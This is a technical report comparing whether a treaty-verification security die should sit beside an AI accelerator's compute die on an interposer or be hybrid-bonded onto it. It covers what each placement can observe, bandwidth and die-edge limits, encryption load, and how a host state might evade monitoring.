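# Security dies for AI treaty verification: mounting beside the compute die or bonding onto it

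## The two placements and the treaty setting

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most current accelerators are packages that hold several separate pieces of silicon, called dies, though engineers often refer to the whole package as one chip. One or more compute dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model and its data. Some researchers have proposed adding a small security die to the package, which would report on or limit what the compute die does so that states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Outsiders could audit the security die's design.

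A manufacturer could set the security die beside the compute die on a silicon interposer, a slab that carries the dies and wires them together. Alternatively, it could bond the security die onto the compute die face-to-face, so that their wiring sides touch. The choice affects how much of the compute die's activity the security die can observe and how hard it would be for the owner to use the accelerator without effective monitoring. It also affects how far one party can build and inspect the security die separately, and how the package receives power and sheds heat.

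### What a treaty changes

A company that secures its own accelerators chooses the supplier, owns the hardware and trusts its own logs. A treaty splits these roles among parties that distrust one another. The host state owns and operates the accelerators and has constant physical access to them. The verifying state relies on the security die's reports but can rarely inspect the die. The manufacturer is also subject to a government's authority, and that government may be the host or the verifying state.

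*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Monitors must therefore distinguish training from running existing models and determine how large each training run is. At first, inspectors would do this with continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, because finer control would permit more uses of the hardware with fewer inspections. A security die is a candidate for such a mechanism.

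In principle, a neutral inspector could examine everything and report only a verdict. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that the major powers could find or create a body that all of them would trust with such access, and propose using a device instead. The parties would then have to trust the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and warns that insecure chips may need replacing.

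Publishing the design reduces suspicion but doesn't end it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect physical defences to be even harder to check, since the science behind them is less settled than cryptography. A verifying state fears a flaw that lets the host cheat, while a host state fears a back door that lets others spy on its accelerators or sabotage them.

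One of their remedies is a joint design in which the parties justify every choice to each other. Another is duplication, in which each bloc supplies its own security processor and the device locks if the two outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%, which they consider bearable relative to the price of an AI chip. It would also complicate placement. Two security dies could sit side by side on an interposer, but in a stack they would have to share the face of the compute die or add another layer.

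### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed version of the idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, for which the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors how the chip is used and signs statements about that use. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors across a cluster could combine their records into a claim such as "this model took less than a given amount of FLOP to train", without disclosing the exact amount.

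The main argument for a separate processor is that it is easier to audit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that it can be smaller and simpler than a full accelerator, and that its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. They consider many places to put it, including the compute die itself, the network controller, a plug-in card and a standalone chiplet, which is a die that shares a package with others. A "guarantee chiplet" is fifth in their list of seven high-level technical approaches.

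Building the guarantee logic into the compute die makes it very hard for an attacker to alter signals that never leave the silicon. It also makes it hard for a smuggler to divert chips before the logic is added, because the same lithographic mask prints both. But deep integration into a proprietary design makes outside audits harder and ties the logic to one type of accelerator. A separate security die, or chiplet, has its own masks and can be audited separately, but signals have to cross between the dies, and somebody has to join them. The dies can be connected through an interposer or by a face-to-face bond.

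The closest published work is Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, a poster at a 2025 machine-learning workshop. It places an open-source guarantee chiplet underneath the HBM stacks, where it observes memory traffic directly. The chiplet could take snapshots of memory, record instructions, or recompute random samples of the work to check whether the declared workload is the real one. Petrie argues that this design needs no trust in the compute die, suits accelerators from several makers because HBM follows a common standard, and gains some tamper resistance from the geometry. This report instead considers placements beside or on the compute die. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of those two placements for treaty use, so the comparison here rests largely on inference from engineering done for other purposes, such as faster caches and denser memory.

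Neither placement is close to deployment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty governance mechanisms for feasibility and classes on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as still requiring research and development. A flexHEG prototype exists, but it works from high-resolution measurements of power draw. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected accelerators in frontier AI work: one to four years to enter the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to lose their usefulness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives three to five years as an example of when flexHEGs built directly into chips might arrive, and favours them as potentially more secure. Both placements need the accelerator maker's cooperation, so the longer estimate is safer for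 planning. Ansari also cautions that a single enclosed processor is easier to harden than logic scattered over a chip but creates a single point of failure, which applies to both placements.

### Covert and overt adversaries

The level of security needed depends on how the host state would cheat. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly.

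Petrie and Aarne assume that a host state violating a verification treaty would do so covertly, since an open violation would leave nothing to verify. They still imagine a formidable adversary, with hundreds of specialists working in secret, and point out that the host may have helped design or make the security hardware. It could, for instance, have steered the enclosure towards a design that is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. The enclosure only has to ensure that tampering with a large number of devices would be noticed. Ansari reaches the same standard by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards aim at tamper evidence.

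Security is harder when an agreement uses the die to enforce limits on future computing, because the host might denounce the treaty, assign thousands of experts to attack the die and repeat a successful attack across its whole fleet. Evidence of tampering would then come too late to matter, so Petrie and Aarne want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

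The test for choosing a placement depends on the adversary. If the host is covert, the test is whether cutting off or replacing the security die leaves a mark that inspectors can find. If the host is overt, the mark is irrelevant, and the test is whether the compute die still works afterwards and how much time and equipment the attacker needs for each package. A state that wants to evade a limit on training may have to alter thousands of devices, whether it acts covertly or overtly, while a spy may learn a secret from just one.

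### Beside the compute die

The bottom layer of a side-by-side package is the package substrate, a small organic circuit board with solder balls that join it to the server's board. Solder bumps on top of the substrate hold the interposer. *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, by Loh and Swaminathan of the chip designer AMD, describes a silicon interposer as in effect a chip whose job is to connect other chips. Its metal layers are made with the same process steps as the wiring of an ordinary die. Vertical conductors called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the interposer and bring power and external signals up from the substrate.

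Microbumps, which are tiny solder joints, attach the dies to the interposer. The compute die usually lies face down, with its wiring side towards the interposer, and the HBM stacks sit along its edges. A heat spreader or cold plate sits on top and draws heat out through the backs of the dies. The interposer is made of silicon because the memory needs thousands of parallel wires in a small area, far more than an organic substrate can provide. Most interposers are passive and contain only wires. An active interposer also contains transistors, so a designer could build security logic into it.

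A security die mounted beside the compute die would occupy its own area of the interposer, with its own microbumps below and its own part of the cooler above. It would connect to the compute die only through wires in the interposer.

In current products, though, "interposer" covers more than one kind of structure. TSMC's *CoWoS* page describes three versions of the company's packaging technology for AI processors. CoWoS-S is the full silicon slab, and it reaches about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. For anything larger, TSMC recommends CoWoS-R, which uses layers of polymer and copper, or CoWoS-L, a moulded interposer with small silicon links embedded where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. A security die added late could use fine wiring anywhere on a full slab, but on CoWoS-L the designers would probably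 have to give it its own embedded link or accept coarser wiring.

### Bonded to the compute die

Bonding the security die onto the compute die leaves the lower half of the package much the same. If the accelerator uses HBM beside the compute die, it still needs an interposer or embedded silicon links. One level up, a stack of two dies replaces the single compute die.

Loh and Swaminathan explain the hybrid bond that holds such a stack together. Both surfaces have copper pads set in oxide, an insulator. The manufacturer brings the surfaces together so that the oxides form covalent bonds, then heats the assembly until the copper pads fuse. Because the joint has no solder bumps or filler around them, the pads can sit much closer together and heat passes through more easily than in a microbumped stack.

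The dies can be stacked face-to-back or face-to-face. In a face-to-back stack, the wiring side of one die meets the silicon side of the other, so every signal between them has to pass through a TSV. In AMD's V-Cache, for example, a memory die sits on top of a processor die and connects to it through TSVs in the processor die. In a face-to-face stack, the two wiring sides meet, and signals cross directly between their metal layers. The lower die still needs TSVs to bring power and external signals up from the package.

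When the security die is bonded to the compute die, designers must choose which goes on top, and both options have drawbacks. If the small security die goes on top, the compute die has to lie face up and draw its power through its own silicon, and the security die sits between it and the cooler. AMD surrounds the V-Cache memory with blank silicon so that heat from the processor cores can escape, and a security die smaller than the compute die would need something similar. If the security die goes underneath, the compute die stays next to the cooler, but all its power and outside traffic must come up through or around the security die. The security die would also be harder to keep small, because it would have to support the compute die, either alone or with other silicon beside it.

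### Pitch and connection density

The pitch of a connection is the distance between the centres of neighbouring joints. On a square grid, a pitch of *p* micrometres (µm) allows 1,000,000 / *p*² connections per square millimetre, so halving the pitch quadruples the number.

Microbumps on an interposer have pitches of 40 to 55 µm, compared with 150 µm for bumps on an organic substrate, according to a 2021 NASA presentation. The Open Compute Project's *Proposed Standardization of Chiplet Models for Heterogeneous Integration* gives a wider range, 30 to 80 µm, for highly parallel chiplet interfaces. TSMC's SoIC family stacks dies using either microbumps or hybrid bonds. AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress* reported a 2024 roadmap for the microbump version, with pitches of 25 µm and then 16 µm. The hybrid-bond version started at 9 µm in 2023 and reached 6 µm in 2025,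 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*, and SemiWiki's *TSMC Brings Packaging Center Stage with Silicon* confirms that 6 µm is in production.

| Connection | Pitch (µm) | Connections per mm² | Source for pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps on organic substrate | 150 | 44 | NASA |
| Microbumps on silicon interposer | 55 to 40 | 330 to 625 | NASA |
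| Microbumped stack, 2025 and 2027 roadmap | 25 and 16 | 1,600 and 3,900 | AnandTech |
| Hybrid bond, 2023 | 9 | 12,300 | Tom's Hardware |
| Hybrid bond, 2025 | 6 | 27,800 | Tom's Hardware |
| Hybrid bond, planned for 2029 | 4.5 | 49,400 | Tom's Hardware |

A hybrid bond at a 9 µm pitch offers about twenty times the density of 40 µm microbumps. A security die of 10 square millimetres could have about 123,000 joints instead of 6,250. These counts are upper limits, because power and ground take up many of the joints and designers rarely fill the grid. Planned pitches may also prove optimistic. TSMC's 2024 roadmap aimed for 3 µm in 2027, but the company now expects 4.5 µm by 2029.

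The orientation of the stacked dies can affect connection density more than pitch does. Tom's Hardware cites the chip designer Broadcom for a practical density of 1,500 signals per square millimetre in a face-to-back stack, and gives 14,000 for face-to-face. The face-to-back figure is lower because TSVs are large and take space away from transistors. A 9 µm grid cannot hold 14,000 joints per square millimetre, so the face-to-face figure must assume a finer pitch; at 6 µm it would use about half the pads. The face-to-back figure is the more discouraging one for treaty designers, because it is only two to five times the best that microbumps on an interposer could offer. A face-to-back stack therefore loses most of the density that makes bonding attractive.

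### What accelerators use now

Nearly all leading accelerators already place dies side by side. Tom's Hardware calls CoWoS the de facto standard for advanced AI processors with HBM, and The Next Platform reported in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD use it for their graphics processors. Joshua Rubin, a packaging engineer formerly at IBM, describes Nvidia's Rubin accelerator as two reticle-sized compute dies with an input/output die on either side. He estimates its interposer at about five reticles. That is well past TSMC's limit for an all-silicon interposer, so the accelerator probably relies on embedded links.

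AMD's accelerators combine an interposer with hybrid bonding. AMD (2024) describes the MI300X, released in 2023, as a mixture of side-by-side and stacked technology. According to Joshua Rubin, the later MI355X has compute dies in groups of four on top of base dies that handle input, output and cache, with HBM alongside. Dies in the MI300 series are bonded face-to-back because TSMC's first-generation process allowed no other orientation. The same is very likely true of the MI355X, released in 2025, because TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists two generations of face-to-back bonding in production and the first face-to-face process as still under qualification.

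Face-to-face bonding has since reached products, but the documented examples don't bond a security die to a compute die. TechInsights' *Fabs Unpacked* identifies it in Apple's M5 Pro, a consumer processor. Fujitsu's Monaka, a data-centre CPU due for volume production in 2027, bonds processor dies face-to-face onto memory dies at the older 9 µm pitch. Tom's Hardware reports that Monaka's designers avoided stacking logic on logic because of heat, and that Broadcom considers face-to-face stacking crucial for future AI processors. A security die is logic, so bonding it to a compute die would require the logic-on-logic stacking that Fujitsu and Broadcom avoided in Monaka. The interposer placement adds one die to a kind of package that accelerator makers already build in volume.

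## What a security die on the interposer can observe

A security die on a passive interposer receives only the compute-die signals that the designers bring out through microbumps and route to it. They could provide a management link, over which the compute die reports on its own activity, or a passive copy of the traffic between the compute die and a neighbouring die. They could also put the security die in-line, so that this traffic must pass through it.

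More than 140 companies support Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard for links between dies. Nvidia connects the two compute dies of its Rubin accelerator with its own interface, so UCIe figures indicate what current packaging allows but don't describe Rubin.

### A management link

A UCIe link has a slow channel for set-up and supervision, called the sideband, alongside its main data wires. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) gives the sideband's rate as 800 megabits per second in each direction, compared with 512 gigabits per second for the main wires of a 16-lane link. The sideband is fast enough to carry a log of the kernels, or small programs, that an accelerator runs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator may process ten kernels a second and that a kilobyte can describe each one, so the log would use a ten-thousandth of the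 sideband's capacity. Copying the 288 gigabytes of memory on a Rubin accelerator, however, would take 48 minutes over the sideband, compared with 4.5 seconds over the main wires.

With a management link, the security die can keep a signed record of kernels, performance counters and temperatures, and compare it with the workload the operator declared. It can also recompute samples of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, the generation before Rubin. But all this evidence comes from the compute die. If the compute die's designers had built it to cheat, it could run a prohibited workload while sending the security die correct inputs and results from a permitted one.

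According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, Rubin's memory controllers are on its compute dies, so a security die could read the accelerator's memory only through the silicon under suspicion. Authenticating the compute die isn't enough either, because a genuine die can still send false counts. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, describe a protocol for verifying that each die in a package is genuine, and acknowledge that it doesn't detect hidden Trojans. An independent measurement of power draw would make false reports harder to sustain, because an attacker would have to modify the hardware to falsify the measurement.

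A management link can also give a security die some control over the package. UCIe provides for a "director chiplet" that manages the other dies. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* explains that the director loads firmware into the others at start-up, and that a shared wire lets any die trigger an emergency shutdown at the power supply. The wire exists to prevent overheating, but a security die could use it to stop the whole package. A security die acting as director could also identify the firmware it had supplied, though it couldn't confirm that the compute die was running it faithfully.

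The link between the dies suits occasional checks better than constant ones. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) simulated a processor that paused for two or eight clock cycles whenever a chosen event needed a check. Function returns were the rare event and conditional branches the frequent one. The paper concluded that checks on frequent events should stay on the main die, while checks on rare ones could move to a separate chiplet. The processor slows down because it waits for an answer. A security die that only records events would avoid this delay but would still need enough wires to receive the event data, and the paper lists hardware monitors among the features that need many connections for their size.

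### A passive copy of a link

With a copy of the traffic, the security die would depend less on the compute die's reports. If it received everything that passed between the compute die and an input/output die, it could measure how much data moved and when, and compare the contents with the declared workload. It couldn't delay or block the traffic, so if it fell behind, the accelerator would keep running at full speed and the security die's record would have gaps.

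A passive interposer probably could not deliver such a copy at current speeds. Each data wire in a UCIe link carries signals from one transmitter to one receiver. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Update* (2025) gives a top rate of 64 billion transfers per second (64 GT/s) and a reach of less than 2 millimetres on advanced packages. At that rate, the receiver has to absorb the signal so that it doesn't reflect back along the wire. A branch to a second receiver would weaken and distort the signal for both, and an interposer without transistors cannot restore it. Slower links might tolerate a branch, but nobody appears to have published such a design. The compute die could transmit everything twice, but the security die's copy would be accurate only if the two transmissions were identical.

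If the compute die encrypts its traffic before it reaches the copied wires, a security die without the keys can learn only the traffic's volume and timing. Nvidia describes Rubin's confidential computing features as designed to protect data in transit. Volume and timing might be enough to show that an accelerator declared as working alone was exchanging large amounts of data with others, but the security die could infer little about the purpose.

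### The in-line position and the flexHEG interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a flexHEG component on the data path an "interlock". In their design, all data and instructions enter the accelerator through the interlock, so it can record, delay or refuse them. Because it works from the accelerator's inputs and outputs, the verifying state needs little knowledge of the circuitry between them. They expect this to speed up adaptation to new accelerators and reduce how much proprietary information chip designers must share.

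The interlock can also handle encryption. Before a workload starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor generates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends it to them. Only those recipients can read the traffic, so the guarantee processors can determine which accelerators make up the cluster. Network switches that do arithmetic on the data passing through them would need their own guarantee processors to decrypt it. A host could still have the compute die scramble its data before the interlock receives it, so the agreement would need a rule about data that the operator cannot explain.

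An in-line die that can't keep up with the accelerator will slow it down, so the die may need an upgrade whenever the accelerator gets faster. Petrie and Aarne would ideally have the guarantee processor read a simple buffer on the data path and control the encryption hardware, while other circuits handle the rest of the high-speed link.

The demands on the interlock grow as it moves from the network towards the HBM, because an accelerator moves far more data to and from its memory than over its external links. Petrie and Aarne report that the HBM on Nvidia's H100 carries about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s), while NVLink, which joins accelerators to one another, carries 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and the PCIe connection towards the broader network carries 128 GB/s.

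They then estimate how much of the chip's computing power encrypting each path would use. A common method, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, takes roughly 50 operations per byte to encrypt and 25 to authenticate. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Encrypting NVLink traffic would therefore use 900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3%, of that capacity. The same calculation gives 11% for HBM. The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, but the stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.

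Rubin's bandwidths are several times higher. Nvidia's description of the architecture lists up to 22 TB/s for HBM, 3,600 GB/s for NVLink and 256 GB/s for PCIe. Nvidia's specification page for the full rack lists only 19.2 TB/s for HBM and 3 TB/s for NVLink per accelerator, along with 17.5 × 10^15 dense 8-bit floating-point operations per second. The table uses the higher bandwidths because a security die has to handle the peak bandwidth.

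| Data path | H100 bandwidth (GB/s) | H100 encryption load | Rubin bandwidth (GB/s) | Rubin encryption load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 | 11% | 22,000 | 9.4% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% | 3,600 | 1.5% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% | 256 | 0.1% |

The percentages fell because computing power grew faster than bandwidth, but this doesn't help a separate security die, which has to encrypt the data with its own circuits. Encrypting all of Rubin's HBM traffic would take 1.65 × 10^15 operations per second, or 83% of what an H100 can perform. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated encryption circuits should be far more efficient than general arithmetic units. They can also do most of the cipher's computation before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. Network controllers already encrypt data in-line at up to 100 GB/s.

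Some of the load is avoidable. If one tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the whole package, the traffic between the compute die and the HBM stays inside it and may not need encryption. For traffic between accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random selection of data blocks. If the receivers check a fraction *f* of the blocks, an attacker who alters *k* of them goes undetected with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. If they check one block in a hundred, an attacker who alters 300 blocks would go undetected about 5% of the time, but one who alters a single block would go undetected 99% of the time. The scheme also leaves the data readable to anyone who taps the cable.

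### How much die edge an in-line position needs

Neighbouring dies on an interposer connect along their edges, so edge length limits how much traffic a small die can handle. The UCIe Consortium gives 2,634 GB/s per millimetre, counting both directions, at the top rate of 64 GT/s. *Beyond Capacity* (2026), a proposal for joining processors to new kinds of memory, describes UCIe modules 0.389 millimetres wide. Four of them together carry 2,048 GB/s each way, or about 1,317 GB/s per millimetre in each direction.

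An in-line die needs one link to the compute die and another to the destination, which doubles the die edge required. It also needs spare capacity. *Beyond Capacity* assumes that only 1,600 of the 2,048 GB/s is usable, leaving about 22% for losses, and the last column of the table applies the same allowance. Besides PCIe and NVLink, a Rubin package has an 1,800 GB/s NVLink-C2C link to the host processor, and data could leave through it unchecked if the interlock didn't cover it.

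| Rubin traffic | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Edge per side (mm) | Both sides (mm) | Both sides with allowance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 256 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NVLink-C2C | 1,800 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| NVLink | 3,600 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| All three | 5,656 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| HBM, half reads and half writes | 22,000 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| HBM, reads only | 22,000 | 16.7 | 33.4 | 42.8 |

A square security die of 10 square millimetres has sides of about 3.2 millimetres. It could carry all the traffic that leaves the package, using about 2.7 millimetres on each of two opposite sides. Sending the die a passive copy of the traffic instead would not reduce the edge length needed, because half the data wires in a standard UCIe module are for transmitting, and a die that only receives would leave them unused.

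The calculation assumes that both neighbours are within 2 millimetres and use dense links. Rubin's layout makes this plausible, because its input/output dies are separate from the compute die and a security die could sit between them. The package has two input/output dies, so the designers would probably need a security die for each. Replacing an input/output die with a security die would be much harder, because the security die would then have to carry the off-package links. *RailX* (2025), a design for large training networks, puts the density of those links at up to 128 GB/s per millimetre, about a twentieth of the UCIe figure. At that density, NVLink alone would take 28 millimetres of edge, so the security die could not be small or simple.

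HBM traffic is too much for one small die. It can be almost all reads at times, which leaves half the wires of a two-way link idle and doubles the edge required. Designers could instead put a security die in front of each HBM stack, of which Rubin has eight according to SemiAnalysis. Each die would need about 2.7 millimetres per side, even for reads alone. But the package would then hold eight extra dies, and every memory access would take an extra hop. Petrie and Aarne warn that space near the accelerator and its HBM is especially constrained because the layout affects memory latency.

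### Activity that never crosses the interposer

Even an in-line die on every external path observes only what leaves the compute die. Calculations that use data already held in on-die memory produce no traffic on the interposer. Observing them directly would require taps on internal signals, which a bonded security die could use.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to security chiplets in general. It considers packages that combine dies from several vendors, some of them untrusted, with one chiplet as the root of trust, the component on which the security of the rest depends. The paper argues that this chiplet can observe only what the on-chip network delivers to it, so a malicious die can misbehave undetected, and that a Trojan in the network could defeat the chiplet's defences. It favours transaction monitors inside an active interposer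 instead. The objection is, if anything, stronger for a passive interposer, because all the routing logic is in the dies and the compute die controls what reaches the wires. It is most serious for a security die on a management link. An in-line die at least receives everything that leaves by its path, provided that the host cannot route around it.

The large training runs a treaty would cover have to move data between chips because on-die memory is small. Even Nvidia's Groq 3, a processor built around fast on-chip memory, has only about 500 megabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is less than 0.2% of the HBM on a Rubin accelerator, and training has to store more than the model itself. Training a large model therefore requires using HBM or spreading the work across many chips. Petrie and Aarne add that each accelerator in isolation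 may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and that the flow of data between accelerators reveals the larger workload.

They turn this into a method for counting the operations behind a model. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. It attaches this log to any data it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries and, where both logs list the same accelerator, keeps the higher count. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first accelerator would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators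 exchange.

The method depends on knowing how many operations the local accelerator performed, which an in-line die cannot observe. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, inspecting the kernels or estimating the number from power use. Using performance counters would again mean relying on the compute die's own reports. A cruder alternative is to assume that the compute die ran at its maximum rate whenever it had power. This would never undercount if the maximum were known, but it would count ordinary use of existing models as if it were training.

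A host could also split a run into parts and bring the results of one part into the next as "external data". Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for incoming data, or else delay it. In their example, the hardware halts each workload at 10^26 operations and holds external data for three months. Reaching 10^27 would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months. They think a delay of seconds might be enough against parts that run in parallel.

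How well the answer to Williams and colleagues holds up depends on the size of run that the agreement covers. At its peak 8-bit rate, one Rubin accelerator would take about 660 days to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a host that wanted to finish sooner would have to use several and send data between them over NVLink. A full rack of 72 could do it in about nine days. But a single accelerator could reach 10^22, the draft's threshold for monitoring, in less than a week, with little external traffic apart from loading the training data and exporting the finished model. An in-line die on the network side would observe little of such a run beyond those transfers. A die between the compute die and the HBM would observe much more, because the run would probably use the memory constantly.

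## What a security die bonded to the compute die can observe and control

A security die bonded to the compute die could observe a training run that never leaves one accelerator, because it would receive signals from inside the compute die. Designers would add taps, which copy chosen internal signals across the bond. They could also add circuits that let the security die block or change a signal. Both ideas come from research on ordinary processors, published between 2006 and 2013. That research was intended for debugging and high-security computing, not treaty verification.

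### The control-plane research

*Introspective 3D Chips* (Mysore, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) proposed stacking a second die on a processor to record its activity, which would help programmers find faults in their software. Most buyers would never use the recording hardware, so a manufacturer could add the die only to processors sold to developers, and other buyers would not have to pay for it.

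One study used the floor plan of Intel's Pentium 4 to work out which signals a second die would need. Each instruction would require 168 connections: 32 each for its address, a memory address, a memory value and a register value, plus 40 to identify the operation and the registers. Another seven would report events such as cache misses. The design allows for 1,024 connections, roughly enough for six instructions per clock cycle. At 2 GHz these would carry 256 GB/s, so the design filters the data before a small processor analyses it.

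Mysore and colleagues also estimated that putting the same hardware on the processor die would take about 5.7 metres of wire and 20,000 buffers (small amplifiers that keep a signal strong), because signals from all over the chip would have to travel to one place. Stacking cut the buffers on the processor to 1,024, one per connection. It also cut the extra power for moving the data from 23% of the processor's consumption to 8%.

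Researchers at two University of California campuses and the Naval Postgraduate School then gave the second die the ability to intervene. In papers from 2008 to 2013, they called the processor the computation plane and the security die stacked on it the control plane. *3D Security* (Huffmire, Kastner and colleagues, 2012) lists three uses for a control plane: providing trusted services such as encryption, isolating parts of the processor from one another, and passive monitoring. A treaty would mainly need monitoring, and perhaps some power to restrict the compute die.

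The group's measurements come from circuit simulations and designs synthesised for standard or reprogrammable chips. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the control plane as a proposed architecture.

### Five circuits for reading and changing signals

*Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration* (Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, 2010) defines five basic circuits and counts the vertical connections, or posts, that each needs per signal. The last column of the table suggests how a treaty might use these circuits.

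| Circuit | Effect | Posts per signal | Possible treaty use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Stops a signal on the compute die | 1 | Halting a processing unit |
| Tapping | Copies a signal to the security die | 2 | Counting operations |
| Rerouting | Sends a signal to the security die only | 3 | Holding data for a check |
| Inserting | Sends a signal from the security die to the compute die | 2 | Returning data after a check |
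| Overriding | Replaces a signal with one from the security die | 3 | Refusing an operation |

Suppose designers tap the wire that signals one of an accelerator's matrix units to start a calculation. *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues, 2010) describes a tap that would use a transistor to connect this wire to a branch leading to the security die. The security die switches the transistor on through one post. A copy of each start signal then passes through the transistor, a buffer and the compute die's metal layers, and crosses the bond through the second post. The security die adds one to its count, while the original signal continues to the matrix unit.

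An override has to break a connection that must work normally when no security die is present. Valamehr and colleagues put a transistor in the wire and add a resistor that keeps the transistor on by default. Their example is the "write enable" signal, which allows new data to replace old data in a cache, a small, fast memory. To refuse a replacement, the security die switches off the transistor through one post, which breaks the connection. It then uses a second post to switch on another transistor beyond the break, and a third to send its own "do not write" signal, so the cache keeps the old data.

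In simulations using 45-nanometre transistor models, the circuits worked with or without a control plane. That was a commercial advantage, but under a treaty it would help a host that wanted to remove the security die.

### Bandwidth, area and the cache monitor

Valamehr and colleagues compared three locations for security logic. The bandwidths in the table follow from their widest buses and the listed clock rates.

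| Location | Bus width (bytes) | Clock | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the processor die | 1–16 | Over 2 GHz | 32 | Depends on wire length, often long |
| Separate co-processor | 1–8 | About 400 MHz | 3.2 | Over 200 cycles |
| Stacked control plane | Up to 128 | Over 2 GHz | 256 | Low |

The co-processor in this comparison is a separate chip on the circuit board, so its figures are a poor guide to a die on an interposer. At current UCIe densities, about 0.2 millimetres of die edge could carry 256 GB/s in one direction, so bandwidth is a weak argument for bonding if the aim is to collect a modest set of signals. The stronger argument is that internal signals must cross the compute die to its edge before an interposer die can receive them. The Pentium 4 estimate of 5.7 metres of wire was for gathering signals in this way.

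Bonding avoids those wires only where the two dies overlap. Mysore and colleagues assumed that the second die was as large as the processor, so every signal could go straight up. A compute die at the reticle limit has an area of about 820 square millimetres, so a security die of 10 square millimetres would cover little more than 1% of it. Designers would have to run long wires across the compute die, or make the security die much larger and use most of it for wiring. An accelerator with two compute dies, such as Rubin, would probably need a security die on each.

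The connection points themselves take up little space. Mysore and colleagues put the extra area at 0.021 square millimetres, or about 0.008% of the processor. Valamehr and colleagues cite the earlier work as estimating less than 2% extra area, but in the original paper that figure is for power.

The monitor that the control-plane group tested in most detail protects a shared cache. A spying program can fill the cache, let another program run, and then time its own memory accesses to see which of its data the other program displaced. The pattern can reveal an encryption key. The monitor records which program owns each protected section of the cache and overrides the write-enable signal when another program would displace the owner's data. Valamehr and colleagues estimated that the monitor would need fewer than 100 posts on a small ARM processor.

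When synthesised for a reprogrammable chip, the cache ran at about 151 MHz with or without the monitor. Adding the monitor increased the cache's logic from 468 basic elements to 749, or 60%. The paper describes the added area as negligible, which is reasonable for the compute die because the extra logic would sit on the control plane. Still, the result suggests that a die controlling many parts of an accelerator could become large. In a separate simulation with standard benchmarks, locking a quarter of a 32-kilobyte cache reduced instructions completed per cycle by an average of 0.2%.

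The speed result may not carry over to an accelerator. The synthesis left out the vertical connections, for which the paper allows a worst-case delay of 0.29 nanoseconds between opposite corners of the two dies. That delay is small compared with the test design's 6.6-nanosecond clock cycle, but at 2 GHz a cycle lasts only 0.5 nanoseconds, which is shorter than a worst-case round trip to the security die. A tap can tolerate this because a count can lag behind the event, but an override has to arrive in time, so designers would need to place its logic close to the signal or slow the compute die down.

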